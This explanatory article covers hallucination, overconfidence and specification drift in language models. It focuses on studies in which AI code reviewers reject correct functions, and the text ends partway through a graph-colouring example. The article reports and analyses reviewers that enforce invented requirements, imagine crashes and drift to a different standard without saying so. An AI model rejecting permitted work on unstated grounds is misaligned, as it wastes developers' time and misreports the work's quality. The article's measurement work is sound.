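# Hallucination, overconfidence and specification drift in large language model reasoning

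## What are hallucination, overconfidence and specification drift?

Hallucination, overconfidence and specification drift are three ways a large language model's reasoning can go wrong. A model hallucinates when it presents as fact something that neither its input nor the world supports. It is overconfident when its confidence in its answers exceeds its accuracy. A specification is a statement of what a program or an answer must do. Specification drift occurs when, partway through a task, the model starts working to a different specification from the one the user gave it, without being asked to or saying so.

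*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) examines code review, which means judging whether a program meets its requirements. Its main finding is that language models often reject correct programs. In their survey of earlier work, Jin and Chen write that researchers have widely discussed hallucination, overconfidence and specification drift as problems for the reliability of reasoning systems, and that the risks are worse with code. A model may infer constraints that do not exist, speculate without evidence about runtime failures (crashes and errors while a program runs), or hold the code to stylistic conventions that are irrelevant to the requirement.

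The passage defines none of the three terms. Jin and Chen support it by citing a survey of hallucination, a large benchmark of language models and the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4. The literature has usable definitions of hallucination and calibration (the agreement between confidence and accuracy), but specification drift is harder to define.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the slightly longer text. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product, in which each token depends on all the tokens before it:

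P(y₁ … y_T) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1})

This loop matters for the failures in two ways. First, nothing in it checks a sentence against the input or the world before the sentence appears, and the same computation produces both supported claims and merely plausible ones. Second, the model conditions on its own earlier output. If it writes in its third sentence that a function must reject negative numbers, that statement is in the context for the tenth sentence, along with the user's actual request.

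*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. They first pre-train it on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token. The pre-trained model is good at completing text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. They then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce outputs that score well on a second model trained to predict human preferences.

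A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before it answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant training method as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, often with rewards for answers that a program can verify. Such training can produce longer traces and passages where the model revisits its own work.

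The trace is ordinary model output, though, generated by the same token-by-token procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the trace can contain hallucinations, and that the orderly, coherent responses of reasoning models make them look more reliable than they may be. A trace also does not necessarily record how the model reached its answer. Hu and colleagues use "unfaithfulness" for a mismatch between a model's internal computation and its written reasoning. This is different from faithfulness to the input, the sense used in definitions of hallucination.

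### Hallucination

In computer vision, "hallucination" was at first a favourable term for filling in useful detail in a low-resolution image. Later it came to mean an object in a caption that was not in the picture, and researchers on text generation use it in a similar way. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which Jin and Chen cite, gives as the standard definition content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The source is whatever the model had to work from, such as an article to summarise, a table to describe or the history of a conversation.

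Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations by their relation to that source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts it. In one of their examples, an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, an article reports that COVID-19 vaccine trials have begun but that a vaccine is unlikely within the year, and the summary adds that China has started clinical trials. That may well be true, and Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic content is not always wrong and can even help by supplying background. People tolerate very little of it in a summary but more in open conversation, where a reply should also be engaging.

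Additions can be far more common than contradictions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), three annotators marked the unfaithful passages in machine-written summaries. The system with the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucination, or adding material the article doesn't support, had a built-in mechanism for copying from the article. It still added unsupported material in 63.3 percent of its summaries, and contradicted or garbled the article in 19.9 percent. A summary counted only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. These systems were much weaker than current ones, so the rates are of historical interest, but the imbalance is still worth keeping in mind when a model works from a specification and could add requirements to it.

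Hallucinations can also be divided by what the statement should agree with. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input, whether or not it is true, and a factuality hallucination as a false claim about the world, whatever the input. Huang and colleagues use the same two categories for large language models because people now ask these models open questions without supplying a source text. Their example of a factuality failure is an answer claiming that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Under faithfulness, they list departures from the instruction, departures from the supplied context, and internal contradictions, such as a solution that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

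The two divisions overlap, and researchers use the terms differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) says a factuality hallucination can be either intrinsic or extrinsic. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. Keeping the two separate is better for code review, as a very small program shows.

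An added requirement is a constraint that a reviewer enforces even though the specification neither states nor implies it. For example, the code `sum(xs)/len(xs)` correctly implements the specification "return the mean of a non-empty list of numbers". A reviewer who rejects this code because it doesn't check that every element is a number has added a requirement, since the specification already guarantees a list of numbers and doesn't require a check. Adding the check is reasonable general advice, and many programmers would do so in a public function.

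This is a faithfulness failure because the reviewer got its input wrong, whether or not type checks are good practice. In Ji and colleagues' terms the demand looks extrinsic, because the specification neither requires nor forbids type checks. One could object that a specification is meant to list every requirement, so leaving type checks out means they are not required, and the reviewer has contradicted it. Jin and Chen remark that many of the rejections they saw resemble "requirement hallucination", and they call over-correction (the tendency to find fault with correct work) related to hallucination but not identical with it. They acknowledge that they did not sort the rejections into intrinsic and extrinsic, so the classification here is an application of Ji and colleagues' definitions, not a result from Jin and Chen's study.

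A different reviewer rejects the same code because it will divide by zero on an empty list. Python would raise an error in that case, but the word "non-empty" in the specification rules it out, so the objection is right about the language but unfaithful to the task. The reviewer has predicted a failure that no permitted input can trigger. This is an imagined runtime failure, a claim that code will crash made without evidence from the code and its specification taken together.

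Without the word "non-empty", the specification would not define what should happen with an empty list. It would be underspecified, meaning that it would leave open which of several behaviours the user wants, and the same remark about division by zero would be a sensible question.

### Overconfidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. If only 60 percent of those answers are right, the model is overconfident. Its confidence may be a figure or phrase it writes ("I am certain that…") or a probability that researchers extract from its computation, and the two may differ.

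Overconfidence is a pattern over many answers, so no single statement can establish it. A reviewer who says the mean function certainly needs type checks, or will certainly crash, may well be overconfident, but even a model that is right 99 times in 100 when it claims 99 percent confidence will be wrong once and sound just as sure.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability that GPT-4 gave to each option on a set of multiple-choice questions with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely for the pre-trained model, but the match was significantly worse after the later stages of training. The report also warns that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and can fail to double-check its work where a mistake is likely. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test did not directly measure confidence in written code reviews, but the result shows that training which makes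 a model more useful can damage its calibration.

The benchmark that Jin and Chen cite, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), measures calibration separately from accuracy. It evaluated 30 models with seven kinds of measure, including these two. The relation between them depended on the task, so a model's accuracy alone does not show how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, but with better calibration on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

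*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that, in an idealised setting where facts are clear-cut, good calibration makes some hallucination unavoidable. Roughly, a calibrated model spreads its probability over statements it cannot tell apart, so it will sometimes generate a false one. The paper interprets OpenAI's result as the same trade-off in reverse, with later training reducing hallucination but worsening calibration. It notes, however, that its notion of calibration applies to the text a model generates, not to its choices on a multiple-choice test. The GPT-4 curves therefore illustrate the argument more than they confirm it.

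Jin and Chen use these terms more loosely. They conclude that language models "are not reliably calibrated" for judging code against its requirements, but they base this on how often the models' verdicts were wrong. A model could reject a lot of correct code and still be well calibrated if its confidence in its rejections was suitably low. High error rates make overconfidence likely in a model that sounds confident, but they do not measure it.

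### Specification drift

The works that Jin and Chen cite do little to clarify "specification drift". Ji and colleagues clarify "hallucination", "faithfulness" and "factuality", but not drift. HELM's seven measures are accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. OpenAI's account of GPT-4's limitations covers invented facts, reasoning errors, gullibility and confident mistakes, but not a change in the task. The best clue to what Jin and Chen meant is their later remark that methods for eliciting more reasoning can produce "longer rationales that drift from the requirement". A rationale is the explanation a model gives for its verdict.

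Specification drift has no settled definition. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta, define it explicitly in *Wink* as any deviation by a coding agent (a model that edits and runs software by itself) from what the user originally asked, a category broad enough to include excessive explanation. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) uses "drift" for a written specification that goes stale because developers change the code without updating the document, which can happen without any model reasoning badly. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes a "prompt and stem drift" that is much closer to Jin and Chen's remark, in which reasoning over many steps gradually departs from the original task as the model omits constraints, forgets details or reinterprets variables.

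Specification drift can be defined as an unannounced and unrequested change in the specification that a model's reasoning or output in fact follows. The change must be unannounced because a user can object to an announced one, as when a reviewer writes "the requirement does not cover empty lists, so I will assume they should return zero." It must be unrequested because a model that follows a user's revised request is doing what it was asked to do. The definition concerns the specification the model in fact follows because a model may be able to repeat the original demands and still break them. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) sets out to count such cases.

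Suppose a reviewer confirms that `sum(xs)/len(xs)` computes a mean, then notes that it cannot handle weights or skip missing values, and that a user might also want the median. If the reviewer rejects the code as inadequate for these reasons, they are judging it as a general statistics library, which nobody asked for, without saying that the standard has changed.

Specification drift overlaps with hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes a faithfulness hallucination as output that drifts from the original input or violates the user's instructions, and by that definition drift is a kind of hallucination. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. They class this as a hallucination because it departs from the instruction, but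 the reply is true, and the model's error was to carry out a different task. It seems more useful to keep "hallucination" for an unsupported statement and "drift" for a change in the standard or task that the model is working to, though some cases will be both.

### Why the three are separable

The three failures tend to occur together. A review that invents a requirement, insists on it and ends up assessing a different program shows all three. Small changes to this example would separate them.

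A model can invent a constraint without being overconfident. Suppose it rejects the mean function for lacking type checks, but gives its verdict a confidence of only 30 percent. If three in ten of its verdicts at that level are right, the model is well calibrated. It has still invented the constraint, and a developer who acts on the verdict will still waste time.

A model can also be overconfident about a real constraint. If the code is instead `sum(xs)//len(xs)`, Python's double slash rounds the result down to a whole number, so the code returns 2 for the numbers 2 and 3 when the mean is 2.5. A model that says it is 99 percent sure this code meets the requirement has misjudged the code, but it has not invented a requirement, because the mean is in the specification. If only 80 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 99 percent are right, its confidence is too high on all 100, including the 80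 correct ones.

Specification drift can occur without an invented fact or excessive confidence. Every observation in the statistics-library review is accurate, including that the function does not handle weights or return a median. The reviewer could make these observations without claiming that the specification mentions either feature, and could be unsure of the conclusion, but the verdict would still answer a question the user did not ask.

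The hardest distinction is between an added requirement and drift, because enforcing even one invented demand changes the specification by one clause. The two differ partly in the evidence needed to detect them. An added requirement is visible in a single claim, which anyone can compare with the specification. Drift can also involve dropping a demand or reinterpreting one without saying so, and then there may be no incorrect sentence to find. Detecting it therefore requires comparing the demands that decided the verdict with the demands the user made. Detecting overconfidence requires a series of verdicts with a confidence attached to each, and a reliable record of which were right.

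## How often do models reject correct code, and what reasons do they give?

In two studies by Jin and Chen, language models judged whether short Python functions matched their written descriptions, without running the code. The models rejected between a fifth and nine tenths of the correct functions, depending on the model, the tasks and the prompt.

### The two studies

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on over 700 tasks from three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain small programming tasks with reference solutions, and QuixBugs contains short algorithms, each with a defective and a corrected version. The models saw only correct code, so every rejection was an error. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 percent of the HumanEval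 solutions.

Using only correct code limits what this number can show. A model that answered "yes" every time without reviewing the code would have scored 100 percent. A low score could come from a model that spots faults well but is too strict, or from one that can't tell good code from bad.

The 2026 study fixes this by pairing the correct solution to each task with a faulty one, giving over 1,400 items in total. The faults are small. For example, one program that should count the digits of a number stops its loop when the number reaches 12 instead of zero. Jin and Chen tested five models: GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash again, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the older Claude, and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

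Both studies used three prompts, which differ in how much the model has to write:

- The short prompt asks whether the code meets the requirement and allows only "yes" or "no".
- The explanation prompt asks for the same verdict, followed by a brief reason.
- The full prompt asks for a verdict, then, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected version of the code.

The full prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so unless the model writes a reasoning trace first, it commits to a verdict before writing any reasons. When the model gives its verdict, the prompts differ only in their instructions. The full prompt also requires two further steps after a "no" but none after a "yes".

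### Error rates

The table gives the 2026 study's rates for HumanEval and its false rejection rates for MBPP. Each cell lists the percentages for the short, explanation and full prompts, in that order.

| Model | False rejection, HumanEval | False acceptance, HumanEval | False rejection, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 2.44 / 0 / 0 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 8.54 / 7.32 / 5.49 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 |
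| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 2.44 / 1.21 / 0.61 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 17.1 / 6.71 / 6.10 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 6.71 / 14.6 / 4.88 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 |

Even with the short prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct HumanEval solutions. Switching to the full prompt changed GPT-4o's results the most. On the 164 HumanEval tasks, its false rejections rose from 43 to 120, while its false acceptances fell from 4 to none. On MBPP, its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. A developer using the full prompt would have missed a handful fewer faults but had hundreds more correct solutions rejected.

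Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted much less. It also accepted faulty code more often, particularly on QuixBugs, where it passed 22.5 percent of the faulty programs under the short prompt. Mistral passed 40 percent of them. False acceptance can therefore also be a substantial problem, and the low rates for GPT-4o and Claude on HumanEval don't hold for language models in general.

Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts push several models towards rejection. Their results support this more clearly for the full prompt, which asks for an explanation and a repair, than for the prompt that asks only for an explanation. Compared with the short prompt, the full prompt raised false rejection in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The explanation prompt raised it in eight, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in one, so it had no consistent effect. Mistral became more lenient on all three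 benchmarks with the explanation prompt.

The 2025 study found a similar pattern, but Jin and Chen overstate it in their summary, where they write that the full prompt lowered accuracy by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. That range describes GPT-4o, whose acceptance of correct code fell by 41.4 points on HumanEval and by about 33 points on each of the other two benchmarks. Gemini lost 6.1 points on HumanEval and none on QuixBugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 11 points on HumanEval and less than 2 on MBPP, where the explanation prompt had raised its score by 9 points.

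### Strictness and skill

When a prompt raises false rejections and lowers false acceptances, it isn't obvious whether the model has become better or worse at reviewing. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a reviewer's skill from its strictness. It assumes that the reviewer gives each function a suspicion score and rejects those that score above a threshold. Faulty functions score higher on average than correct ones, but the scores overlap, and they overlap less when the reviewer is more skilled. A stricter reviewer has a lower threshold, so it catches more faulty functions but also rejects more correct ones.

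The usual measure of skill is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of faulty code rejected) − z(share of correct code rejected)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. A reviewer who cannot tell correct from faulty code has a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that both groups of scores follow normal curves with the same spread, which nobody has checked for these models. Jin and Chen do not calculate d′, so the values below come from their error rates.

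With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 97.56 percent of the faulty HumanEval functions and 26.2 percent of the correct ones:

d′ = z(0.9756) − z(0.262) ≈ 1.97 + 0.64 ≈ 2.6

With the full prompt, it rejected 99.39 percent of the faulty functions and 36.0 percent of the correct ones:

d′ = z(0.9939) − z(0.360) ≈ 2.51 + 0.36 ≈ 2.9

This looks like a small gain in skill, of about 0.3 in d′. With the same prompt change, the threshold moved about 0.4 towards rejection, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. The gain is also fragile, because it depends on Claude's false acceptances falling from 4 of 164 to 1 of 164. If Claude had accepted 2 faulty functions instead of 1, d′ under the full prompt would have been 2.6, the same as before.

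The pattern is even clearer for Gemini, whose d′ on HumanEval is about 2.0 with either prompt, so the full prompt made it stricter but no better at telling correct functions from faulty ones. GPT-4o's d′ can't be calculated directly under the full prompt, because z is infinite when a model rejects every faulty function. The usual correction, which adds half a case to each count, gives a d′ of about 2.6 with the short prompt and 2.1 with the full one. I would not read much into the exact size of that drop, but there is no sign that the longer prompt made GPT-4o better at telling the functions apart.

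<br>

The harm from this strictness depends on how common faults are. Half of the functions in the 2026 study are faulty, which makes measurement easier but is probably unlike most code that reaches a reviewer. The example below applies Claude's HumanEval rates to 1,000 functions, of which 900 are assumed, for illustration, to be correct. The results are again calculated from the published rates.

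| | Short prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions rejected (of 100) | 98 | 99 |
| Correct functions rejected (of 900) | 236 | 324 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 29% | 23% |

The full prompt catches about two more faulty functions than the short one but wrongly rejects 88 more correct ones. On the benchmark, where half the functions are correct, 79 percent of rejections would be right with the short prompt and 73 percent with the full one. The same reviewer's rejections would therefore be right far more often on the benchmark than on mostly correct code.

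Under the short prompt, Claude would accept about 664 correct functions and 2 or 3 faulty ones, so more than 99 percent of its acceptances would be right. If these rates carried over to real work, which is a big assumption, a developer would learn a lot from an acceptance but not much from a rejection.

### The reasons models give

Correct code has no real defect, so a false rejection can only be classified by the fault the model claims to have found. Jin and Chen collected 4,190 rationales for false rejections that models gave under the explanation and full prompts, and sorted each into one of 12 categories by its main reason. They report counts for the four largest categories in their discussion.

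| Category | What the model claims or does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | Says the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no counterexample that anyone could test | 48.2% (2,018) |
| Added requirement | Enforces a constraint that the specification does not contain | 14.1% (589) |
| Boundary error | Claims a mistake at a limit, such as < where ≤ belongs, in code that handles the limit correctly | 13.2% (553) |
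| Misread specification | Overlooks or misinterprets something the specification does contain | 11.7% (492) |
| Overthought edge case | Demands handling of an extreme case that the specification leaves out or the code already covers | |
| Assumed type | Assumes stricter or different input types or formats | |
| Imagined runtime failure | Predicts a crash or error without evidence from the code and specification | |
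| Performance | Treats efficiency as a requirement | |
| Readability | Objects to style or departures from good practice | |
| Precision | Worries about rounding where the specification gives no reason to | |
| Vague description | Gives no concrete evidence or failure case | |
| Other | Fits none of the above | |

The last eight categories share the remaining 538 cases, or 12.8 percent. They include imagined runtime failure, which was therefore the main reason for at most about one in eight false rejections, and probably considerably fewer. Because each rationale has only one category, this doesn't count cases where a model predicted a crash as a secondary complaint.

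The same four reasons are the most common for every model, but their proportions differ. Llama 3.1 8B accounted for 217 of the 589 added requirements, and GPT-4o for 169 of the 553 false boundary errors. The pooled shares give more weight to the models that rejected the most code and to MBPP, by far the largest of the three benchmarks. Based on the error rates, roughly three quarters of the false rejections under these two prompts came from MBPP.

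Jin and Chen infer from these counts that over-correction consists mostly of unsupported claims about what code does or should do, and that complaints about style play a small part. This seems right as a description of the stated reasons. However, the full prompt tells the model to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which may have suppressed some complaints about style.

The "logic error" category is a bigger problem for interpretation, because it holds nearly half the cases and its definition includes claims that the code lacks a step. If the task is to return the mean of a non-empty list, and a model rejects a correct solution because it "fails to validate the input before computing the result", an annotator could label this a logic error or an added requirement. Jin and Chen do not say whether people or a model sorted the cases, and they report no measure of agreement between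 annotators.

A model also invents a requirement when it insists on efficiency that nobody asked for, or on handling an edge case that the specification leaves out. These rejections are counted separately from added requirements. Counting all eight smaller categories as added requirements would raise their share of false rejections from 14.1 to 26.9 percent, but that is too high because the eight include vague rationales and imagined crashes. The share of false rejections based on any invented requirement is therefore somewhere between those two figures, plus however many were classified as logic errors.

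### How far the results hold

Both studies tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their results can be roughly checked against each other. With the short prompt, each model's false rejection rates on MBPP and QuixBugs differ by no more than 2.5 percentage points between the studies. The gap is larger on HumanEval, where GPT-4o falsely rejected 47.6 percent of correct solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2 percent in the 2026 one, and Gemini's rate fell from 40.9 to 25.6 percent. The later study took its HumanEval tasks from a different package, HumanEvalPack, so the tasks may have been worded or formatted differently. That would explain why only the HumanEval rates changed much, but Jin and Chen do not discuss the difference.

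The full prompt produced less stable results. GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 69.1 percent in 2025 to 87.9 percent in 2026 on MBPP, but fell from 89.0 to 73.2 percent on HumanEval. For GPT-4o, the effect has the same direction in both studies and on every benchmark, but its size differs between the studies.

The studies used different versions of Claude, so their Claude results are not directly comparable. With the short prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falsely rejected 43.1 percent of correct MBPP solutions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5 percent. On QuixBugs the rate doubled, from 20 to 40 percent. Since the other two models' rates barely changed on these benchmarks, the newer Claude appears to be the stricter reviewer. It may also be better at finding faults, but the 2025 study included no faulty code to test this.

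There are discrepancies within the 2026 paper too. When Jin and Chen test a remedy, they report the error rates of the full prompt a second time, and some of them differ from the first set:

| Model | False rejection on HumanEval, main results | False rejection on HumanEval, remedy test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
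| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The paper does not explain the gaps. They are too small to matter for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, but they change the conclusion for Gemini, whose false rejection rate in the remedy test is lower than its short-prompt rate on all three benchmarks. By those rates, the full prompt did not make Gemini stricter, and the effect appears in 12 of the 15 combinations instead of all 15. For Claude, the second set of rates gives a d′ of about 2.2 under the full prompt, below the 2.6 of the short prompt, so the apparent gain in skill disappears.

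Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Jin and Chen note that model services can return different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable token. *How Accurate Is AI Code Review?* (Shah, 2026) describes a preprint that gave four models the same 70 Java commits (sets of code changes) five times at this setting and got different answers each round. Jin and Chen also used a single wording for each prompt, and they say several paraphrases would have made a stronger test.

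Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of the description, in which case a model might reject it for a sensible reason. This could help explain why all five models rejected more correct code on MBPP, where a description is usually a single sentence, than on HumanEval, where descriptions usually come with examples. A model that can only answer "yes" or "no" also cannot indicate that the answer depends on what the user meant.

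Ambiguity doesn't explain the effect of the prompts well, though, because the descriptions and code stay the same when the prompt changes. Jin and Chen also raise a more serious possibility, that asking for criticism and repairs implies a different standard. The model might then be answering a question closer to "could this be improved?" than "does this meet the requirement?". It would still be failing to judge the code against its specification, but that wouldn't necessarily mean it can't.

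Finally, the HumanEval functions are small and self-contained. Real reviews involve larger codebases with hidden dependencies, and requirements such as security and speed that a short description may leave out. Shah cites a preprint in which the best of five models had an F1 score of 0.847 on artificially inserted bugs and 0.066 on real bug fixes. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's findings that are right with the share of real problems it finds, and has a maximum of 1. A gap that large suggests that low false acceptance rates on HumanEval are weak evidence of how well models perform in a working codebase.

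### Newer models and reviewers in use

The newest model in the 2026 study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the paired test yet on models released in 2026. The closest evidence on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash comes from a 2025 evaluation that Shah summarises. The two models reviewed 492 blocks of code and made incorrect suggestions on up to 24.80 percent of the correct blocks. The rate roughly doubled when they had no description of the problem. The 24.80 percent figure is close to what Jin and Chen found with the short prompt in 2026, although a wrong suggestion is not quite the same as a rejection.

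Studies of review tools in actual use instead count how many of the tool's comments developers accept or dismiss, because nobody knows in advance which code is correct. The acceptance rate corresponds to the share of rejections that are right in the 1,000-function example, and it can be low even when a tool leaves most correct code alone.

The largest such study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), examined CodeRabbit, a widely installed tool that can draw on the whole repository and on conventional code checkers when it reviews a change. The study covered 31,073 comments from 239 open-source projects, all of which developers had replied to. Developers rejected 56.3 percent of the comments and accepted 36.4 percent, and the remaining 7.3 percent led to discussion.

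Some rejected comments were accurate but conflicted with the project's practices or the developer's intentions. The figure closest to Jin and Chen's subject is for comments about whether code works properly, rather than how easy it is to maintain. Developers rejected 35.8 percent of these as invalid, but the rejected comments include redundant and out-of-scope suggestions, such as a request for something the developer had already done.

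The sample also has a large selection problem. Lin and colleagues started with 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in these projects and kept only those with a reply, about 9 percent. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and may fix the problem without replying when the tool is right. The rejected comments are only about 5 percent of all the comments CodeRabbit left, and the sample can't show how many of the unanswered ones were wrong. Acceptance rose over the period studied, but the data end in September 2025, so they do not cover the models of 2026.

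Reported acceptance rates are lower for other deployments. According to Shah, reviewers accepted 8.1 percent of comments from a tool called RevMate at Mozilla and 7.2 percent at Ubisoft, and 24 of the 37 reviewers surveyed said that reviews took longer. Shah writes for Augment Code, which sells a competing review tool. In the company's own benchmark, its tool had a precision of 65 percent, meaning that about a third of its comments matched none of the comments the company thought the code warranted. Augment Code had revised that reference set before scoring.

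For comparison, Shah reports that Google used to disable a conventional code checker in its review system if developers found more than 10 percent of its warnings unhelpful. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, a study of C++ code at a company with nearly 400 million daily users, lists false alarms among four main obstacles to automated review.

Shah also describes a test of a more recent model, GPT-5.2, on CR-Bench, a set of 584 code changes. The model found 27.01 percent of the known problems in a single pass and 32.76 percent when it critiqued and revised its own review, but its ratio of useful comments to noise fell from 5.11 to 1.95. This resembles the trade-off in Jin and Chen's study, but precision also improved, so revising the review did not simply make the model stricter.

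The other result shows a shift in the opposite direction, toward accepting faulty code. When researchers told six models that a code change was free of bugs, five became worse at detecting vulnerabilities, by 16.2 to 93.5 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate held steady.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test of AI code review in which no person screened the reviewer's comments before the code was changed. One agent wrote solutions to Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro (a software engineering benchmark), another reviewed them, and a third revised them in response. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the change in average score was not statistically significant.

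## When do models infer constraints that nobody stated?

Requirements that the model added were the main reason for about one in seven of the false rejections that Jin and Chen collected. Models also add constraints in other tasks, including logic puzzles, software design and descriptions of users. Some of these additions are reasonable, because nobody can carry out a request without assuming things that the user left out.

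### Stated, implied, default and invented constraints

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that "takes a list of customers' names and returns them in alphabetical order". The table lists four constraints a reviewer might apply.

| Constraint | Relation to the request | A function that breaks it is |
|---|---|---|
| The names come back in alphabetical order | Stated | Wrong |
| No name goes missing | Implied, because a function that dropped a name would not return "them" | Wrong |
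| The original list keeps its old order | A reasonable default, on a point the request leaves open | Acceptable, but worth a comment |
| A name containing a digit causes an error | Invented | Acceptable |

A request implies a constraint if nothing could satisfy the request while breaking the constraint. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, apply this test to contracts. If P is a clause in a contract and H is a claim about what the contract requires, P implies H when the following cannot be true:

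P ∧ ¬H

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A function can return the names in the right order and still rearrange the original list, so the request does not imply that the original must keep its order. A function can also sort the names correctly while accepting digits in them.

The test shows that the request implies neither constraint, but it can't distinguish a reasonable default from an invention. A reasonable default is roughly what most users would choose if asked, though people will disagree about some cases.

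If a user asks for a function that sorts a list of names but doesn't say whether it may change the original list, whoever writes the function has to choose. In Python, `sorted(names)` makes a new list, while `names.sort()` rearranges the existing one. A reviewer doesn't have to choose, because the code already exists. A reviewer who prefers `sorted(names)` can usefully point out that the function changes the original list, but rejecting the function for that reason would wrongly treat the reviewer's default as a requirement the user had stated.

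Contracts show how much ordinary reading depends on guesses like these. Wang and colleagues took examples from ContractNLI, a dataset of claims about real non-disclosure agreements, and relabelled them using the strict test. They moved 89 examples from "entailed" or "contradicted" to "neutral", meaning the clause alone does not settle the claim, and only 18 the other way. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The claim that this may include spoken information became neutral because it relies on the unstated assumption that speech is one of those forms.

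Most readers would make that assumption without noticing, and a model that did not make it would be a poor assistant. Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels. Most of their disagreements were about whether a claim followed from the clause or needed an extra assumption.

### Invented edges in graph colouring

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models on graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines called edges joining some pairs of them. The model must give each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, or say that this is impossible. The prompt listed every edge, so the model could check whether an edge existed instead of guessing.

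A three-vertex example shows how badly one invented edge can distort a graph-colouring problem. Alice, Bob and Carol will each wear a red or a blue shirt to a party. Alice is friends with Bob, Bob is friends with Carol, and no one wants to match a friend. Two of the 2³ = 8 possible assignments work, with Alice and Carol in one colour and Bob in the other.

Suppose the model writes in its reasoning trace that Alice and Carol are also friends. If Alice wears red, Bob must wear blue, and Carol would match one of them in either colour. The same happens if Alice wears blue. None of the eight assignments works, so the model answers "impossible". Every step after the invented friendship is valid, which makes the error hard to notice without checking the original list.

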